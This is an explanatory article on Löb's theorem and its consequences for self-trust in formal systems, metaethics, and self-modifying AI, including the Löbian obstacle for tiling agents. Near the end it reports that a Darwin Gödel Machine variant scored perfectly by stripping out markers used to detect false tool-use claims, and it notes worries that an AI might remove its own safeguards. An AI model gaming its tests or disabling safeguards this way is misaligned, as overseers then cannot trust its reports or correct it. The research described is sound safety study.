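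Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, found that a theory T has a selector proof of W's consistency if and only if T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". This condition holds trivially when W is T. It fails when T is PA and W is PA + Con(PA), also called PA+1, so PA has no selector proof that PA+1 is consistent. By Grobner's theorem, even PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" has a selector proof of its own consistency. So the existence of a selector is no evidence that a system is sound. The evidence has to come from the informal argument, which uses PA's own axioms and would not persuade anyone who doubted them.

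### Which systems can prove which forms of soundness?

In *A classification of incompleteness statements*, Towsner and Walsh (2025) looked for exceptions to the claim that no sufficiently strong theory proves its own soundness. They worked in second-order arithmetic, whose statements can refer to sets of numbers as well as numbers. They compared statements of the form "there is a set such that …" with those of the form "for every set, …", where the rest refers only to numbers. The claim has eight versions because there are three choices between these two classes: which class the theory is sound for, which class the formula defining its axioms belongs to, and which class the theory would have to prove itself sound for.

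Two versions are true and six are false. The claim holds when the theory is sound for the class in question and a formula from the other class defines the theory's axioms. Towsner and Walsh can prove both true versions without a self-referential sentence, which they think makes the proofs clearer.

Four of the failures come from one trick. Take a sound theory U, and define T as "the axioms of U if U is sound, and no axioms otherwise". Since U is sound, T has the same axioms as U. But under this definition, T can prove its own soundness by cases. If U is sound, T is the same theory and is sound too. If U is not sound, T has no axioms and proves nothing false. For the other two failures, Towsner and Walsh show that, given enough background axioms, the theory must falsely prove that one of its own theorems does not fit its definition. These exceptions rely on definitions that a computer cannot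 use to list the axioms, so they don't help PA or Self-PA.

### Trusting rules and trusting oneself

Yudkowsky discussed the three systems during a series on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. He had tried to explain how "do the right thing" differs from "do the human thing" and "do my own thing", and thought he had failed. He suspected he was relying on a habit from mathematical logic, where confusing PA, PA+1 and Self-PA leads to absurdities.

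Yudkowsky concludes that a thought deserves trust because it follows from particular rules you can name, not because you think it. A statement is a theorem of PA when it has a specific proof from fixed axioms. Similarly, he holds that people act morally when specific values and arguments move them, such as the fact that an act would save a life. The principle "Whatever humans approve of is right" is different because it validates all our approvals at once, much as Self-PA's axioms state that whatever Self-PA proves is true.

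Yudkowsky illustrates his view with the Pebblesorters, an imaginary species that cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, although the Pebblesorters have never worked out the rule. No argument would make them stop caring about the size of heaps. Yudkowsky refuses to say that saving a life is "h-right", or right by human standards, in the way that a heap of seven is right by the Pebblesorters' standards. His next post, *No License To Be Human*, explains why being human justifies nothing by itself. Suppose a pill made everyone approve of killing. If "right" meant "whatever humans approve of", killing would become right. On his view, it would still be wrong, but people would have stopped caring, because "right" refers to a fixed standard, just as "prime" refers to the same numbers whatever the Pebblesorters think.

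Löb's theorem doesn't prove any of this. Self-PA is inconsistent, whereas "whatever humans approve of is right" is at worst circular, like the calculator that displays 54. Yudkowsky concedes that humans are not formal systems and that Löb may not apply to them directly. People can't help asking why they should trust their own framework, and their answers tend to rely on that framework. For example, he uses induction to argue that induction works. He says he hasn't been able to show that this is inconsistent, and he suspects it may be valid. So he thinks some self-supporting reasoning may be acceptable, but we can't use the comparison with Self-PA to identify which.

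Some readers thought the view was relativism under another name. One told him to present human values as a preference and become "an out-of-the-closet-relativist". In a later discussion, a critic said he fully understood that "right" was meant to name a fixed standard, and still saw no difference. If relativism means that approving of an act makes it right, Yudkowsky is not a relativist, as the pill example shows. But his critics were concerned that humans came to use "right" for this standard because of how they happened to evolve, and that the Pebblesorters have no reason to care about it. Yudkowsky accepts both points, and the analogy with PA doesn't make them less troubling.

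Other commenters asked whether moral reflection always leads to the same values. On Yudkowsky's account, people's values determine which moral arguments they accept, and those arguments in turn change their values. One commenter thought that the same person could end up with different values after hearing different arguments first. A reader named Jadagul framed this as a test of whether someone who learns two sets of facts would reach the same morality whichever set came first, and he saw no reason why this should always hold. A defender replied that any difference caused by the order is an error that further reflection should correct.

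Yudkowsky answered that he had never claimed there was only one outcome. Under his proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, an AI should act on what people would want after further reflection, but only where those wishes cohere. Where reflection could lead to several outcomes, the AI should keep them all open. He saw a real ethical dilemma if large parts of humanity were already moving toward different outcomes. Jadagul said that this resolved most of the disagreement.

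The reply weakens the analogy with PA, though. The order in which mathematicians find proofs doesn't affect what PA can prove, because its axioms stay fixed. A moral argument that changes someone's values is more like a new axiom. If PA is consistent, we can consistently add either G or its negation to it. If a person's values could likewise develop in two incompatible directions, their present values may not settle which is right.

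## Does the theorem stop an AI from trusting its successor?

In his 2008 writing on Löb's theorem, Yudkowsky noted in parentheses that distrust of a proof system like one's own "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs". In 2013, he and Herreshoff developed this remark into a draft paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves of successors built on the same plan as itself, which in turn approve of similar successors, like a tile repeating across a floor.

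### The obstacle

An AI with proof system T performs an act b only if T ⊢ Safe(b), where Safe(b) is the sentence "act b is safe". The AI is considering whether to build a more capable successor that uses the same rule and the same T. Building the successor is itself an act, so the original AI must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

A parent AI can't establish trust in its successor by checking each of the successor's actions, because the successor will meet situations the parent hasn't foreseen and may find plans the parent couldn't. Its trust therefore has to rest on general facts about how the successor makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

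The parent does know one such fact. Having read the successor's code, it can prove

the successor does b → □Safe(b),

where □ means "T has a proof of". To conclude that the successor's acts are safe, it also needs

□Safe(b) → Safe(b)

for every act b. These are instances of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves such an instance only if it also proves Safe(b). If T proved the instance for every act, it would prove every act safe, including disastrous ones. The parent can therefore delegate only acts that it could have approved itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. This is the Löbian obstacle.

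A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper*, a less technical summary from 2013, thought the parent only had to state that its successor will not act without a proof in T that the act is safe. The parent can prove this statement, which is the first formula above, but it still can't infer "b is safe" from "T has a proof that b is safe".

The obstacle arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the parent. It concerns only proofs that nobody has found yet, because the parent can check any finished proof the successor hands over. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes one way out, which is to let the successor think but not act, so that it serves as a theorem-proving assistant. For an AI that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

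### Weaker and weaker successors

The simplest way around the problem is to give each successor a weaker proof system from the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. A parent using PA+3 has the axiom "if PA+2 proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)", so it can approve a child that uses PA+2. The child can approve a grandchild that uses PA+1, whose own child uses PA. The chain ends there, since PA can justify trust only in fragments of itself.

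Starting at PA+1000 allows more generations, but each is still weaker at mathematics than its parent, even though the AI is supposed to improve. Continuing the series into the infinite ordinals doesn't help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

The 2013 draft gives two ways to have an endless line of agents without this decline. The first uses an infinite sequence of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each proving that the next is sound. These theories are consistent, but they prove some falsehoods.

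The second, Benja Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", lets every agent use the same system, with an extra symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. If the system proves a statement about κ, an agent may infer the same statement about κ − 1, provided κ is greater than 0. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the agent infers something slightly different from what the system proved. Suppose a successor starts work tomorrow and proves that the world will be safe for κ days from tomorrow. Its parent may infer that the world will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow, which is κ days from today, so parent and successor can have the same goal. But the goal has to mention κ, and the agent never proves that the world will be safe forever.

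Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, repaired the first construction by weakening its requirements. Each theory Tₙ is PA plus one axiom: "if n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". ZFC is the standard system of set theory. For any particular n, PA can prove by calculation that n is not the number of such a proof, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA can't prove this for all n at once, so the sequence avoids Löb's theorem. If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are sound.

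Consistency is a weaker guarantee than soundness, but it is enough for goals such as "do not destroy the world". If the world were destroyed, this would happen at a definite time, and a calculation could confirm it (assuming a computer could in principle simulate the world). So if Tₙ₊₁ proved that an act would never destroy the world, but the act did destroy it, Tₙ₊₁ could also prove that the act destroys it and would be inconsistent. The theories still get weaker along the sequence, but only slightly. From some point on, they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

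### The procrastination paradox

The repair doesn't cover goals of the form "do this eventually", and these show how the draft's first construction leads to falsehoods. Suppose an agent must ensure that a button eventually gets pressed. It can press the button itself or leave the job to its successor. If it can prove that its successor's proof system is sound, it can reason: "My successor will act only on a proof that the button eventually gets pressed. Whatever it proves is true. So the button will get pressed, and I can leave it." Every later agent reasons the same way about its own successor, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has proved that someone will.

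The goal "do not destroy the world" doesn't have this problem, because postponing a disaster forever counts as success. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that, in one logical model, naive designs either fall into this paradox or meet the Löbian obstacle. A successful design has to let an agent trust its successor enough to delegate, but not so much that every agent leaves the task to the next.

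Some proof-based agents can do this in suitable environments. Fallenstein and Soares showed that certain agents tile when they can prove some basic helpful properties of their environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) adapted their proof to show that one such environment is a causal graph with a particular structure. A causal graph is a diagram of which events influence which.

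### Proving that there will be a proof

In May 2025 James Payor tried another approach in *Working through a small tiling result*. In his example, someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it the code of another program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The program should take the chocolate and accept many successors, but every program in any chain of successors must also take the chocolate.

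Call a program good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious design accepts X if T proves that X is good. For this program to accept a copy of itself, T must prove that the program is good, which requires

□good(X) → good(X), for every X.

Let X be a program that refuses chocolate. T can prove that X is not good. But by Löb's theorem, if T proved the formula for this X, it would also prove that X is good, and so contradict itself.

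Payor's solution is to change what the program has to prove. Call a program vetted if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* vetted. The new design accepts X if T proves that X is vetted. For a copy of this program to be vetted, we need

□vetted(X) → □vetted(X), for every X,

which is trivially true. The program accepts itself, and it also accepts the earlier design and everything that the earlier design accepted.

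The parent now proves that there will be a proof of safety for each new successor, but it no longer tries to prove in advance that all such proofs are correct. To conclude that every program in the chain takes the chocolate, we still have to assume that T is sound. T can't prove its own soundness, so the people who run the program have to take it on trust.

The new program also rejects some reasonable successors, such as one that accepts X if it can prove that *there is a proof* that X is vetted. Accepting it would require proving □□vetted(X) → □vetted(X), so Löb's theorem applies again. Payor called the method brittle and said another writer had suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

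Löb's theorem also helps here. A commenter objected that "vetted", which refers to itself, might have many incompatible meanings, so that programs using different versions would not trust one another. He withdrew the objection because, by Löb's theorem, all the versions are provably equivalent. The theorem can also show that programs that read each other's code will cooperate. Suppose a program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to show that two copies of this program cooperate with each other.

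### Giving up certainty

Another commenter on Payor's post suggested that a successor only needs to be very likely to keep taking the chocolate. If the risk of failure shrank fast enough with each generation, the whole infinite chain could be almost certain to succeed. Payor replied that the agent would then need a reason to trust the probabilities.

Probabilities do avoid the original obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out how far a system can know its own probabilities. A system that always knew them exactly would contradict itself over a sentence S that means "the probability I assign to S is less than 1/2". If it gave S a probability below 1/2, it would know that S is true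 and should give it probability 1. If it gave S 1/2 or more, it would know that S is false and should give it 0.

Christiano and his co-authors let the system know its own probabilities to any precision short of exact. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does. It can then give S a probability of exactly 1/2 without contradiction, because it can't tell whether that probability is exactly 1/2 or slightly less. They proved that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but no computer could calculate it.

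Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, can be computed in principle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises them over time, like prices in a betting market. It requires only that no easily computed betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Ordinary probability theory is stricter and requires that no bookmaker can devise a set of bets that is certain to take the agent's money, but a bookmaker who knows every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs could always do so.

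A logical inductor also comes to trust its future self. If it learns that its future self will give a statement a certain probability, it tends to adopt that probability now. But this holds only in the long run. Its early beliefs can be almost anything, and an AI may have to decide early whether to make a dangerous modification.

Christiano returned to the question with other co-authors in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which concerns programs that estimate quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. Such a program would trust itself if an argument that *there is* a good argument for a large value were enough to raise its estimate. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but nobody yet knows in detail how such a program would work.

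Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics that avoid Löb's theorem. Standard modal logics of knowledge and belief, where □C means "the agent knows C" or "the agent believes C", satisfy the three conditions that Löb's proof needs, so the theorem holds in them if we also allow sentences that refer to themselves. Logics of knowledge include □C → C for every C, since nobody can know a falsehood. By Löb's theorem the agent then knows everything, just as Self-PA proves everything. A common logic of belief assumes only that the agent never believes a contradiction, but even this assumption makes the logic inconsistent once Löb's theorem holds. Any logic that avoids the theorem has to weaken one of the three conditions or restrict self-reference, so the agent loses some ordinary power to reason about its own beliefs.

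### Agents that maximise expected utility

In *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 call for help with the project, Abram Demski presents tiling as the more general question of when one intelligence can trust another. *Understanding Trust* treats one agent as trusting another if the first, given the chance to modify the second, would not prefer to.

The agents in the paper choose whatever act has the highest expected utility, following a version of updateless decision theory. On this theory, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In the paper's main theorem, the agent can modify itself so that it will take a particular act in one later situation. The proof shows that it never strictly prefers to do so:

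1. Modifying itself is worth exactly as much as only pretending to, and then taking the same later act anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible combination of an act now and an act later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as this if it leaves the later act to its own process of finding the best one.
4. It knows that it will in fact use that process, so it gains nothing by forcing the later act.

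The theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle because the agent doesn't need to know which act it will choose later. But Demski and colleagues admit that step 3 assumes a great deal. The agent must know exactly how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it, without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to a chess player who knows how good the next move will be before finding it. Much like the soundness schema for agents that rely on proofs, the assumption guarantees in advance that later reasoning will turn out well. An agent that uses probabilities can consistently assume this, but that doesn't explain how an agent with limited computing power could know it.

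The follow-up *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to make mistakes in step 3. If it underestimates the later choice by at most ε, it never prefers a modification by more than ε. Small errors therefore do little harm, but the agent tiles fully only if its errors shrink to zero for all possible modifications together as it learns. The theorem covers only modifications that change the response to one situation and do not lead to further modifications.

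### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Today's AI systems don't prove that an action is safe before taking it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, drops this requirement. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests the new versions on programming tasks and keeps an archive of them to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Löb's theorem didn't prevent this improvement because the system didn't depend on proofs.

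A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, the draft's 2013 announcement, had already doubted that self-modification was a separate problem. He pointed out that almost all learning is self-modification, so AI systems were doing it all the time. Another commenter on tiling research preferred to keep the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and let only what it learns change. An AI could become very capable this way without having to approve a new version of its most basic reasoning.

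These objections show that AI systems can improve themselves without solving the problem, but not that the improvements are safe. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect these false claims, so the testing rewarded a change that disabled a safeguard.

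Demski and colleagues worry about a more deliberate form of this. An AI that starts with good safeguards may have a reason to remove them if it expects its later decisions to be worse than ones it could force now. With a tiling theorem, designers would know when an agent has no such reason, but not whether its goals are good, since an agent with bad goals can tile too.

The number of modifications also matters. In a discussion of emulated human brains that edit themselves, one commenter argued that ordinary human judgement could not make a billion changes safely, and that only formally verified proofs would give enough confidence in most of them. Even if only one change in a million did serious harm, about a thousand of a billion changes would.

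Proofs of this kind don't always run into the Löbian obstacle. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each change a program makes to itself should carry a proof. She thinks progress in verification and large language models has made this more realistic. If a fixed checker examines each proof, the program never has to trust an unchecked one. The obstacle returns when the program tries to replace the checker with one that accepts proofs the old checker would reject.
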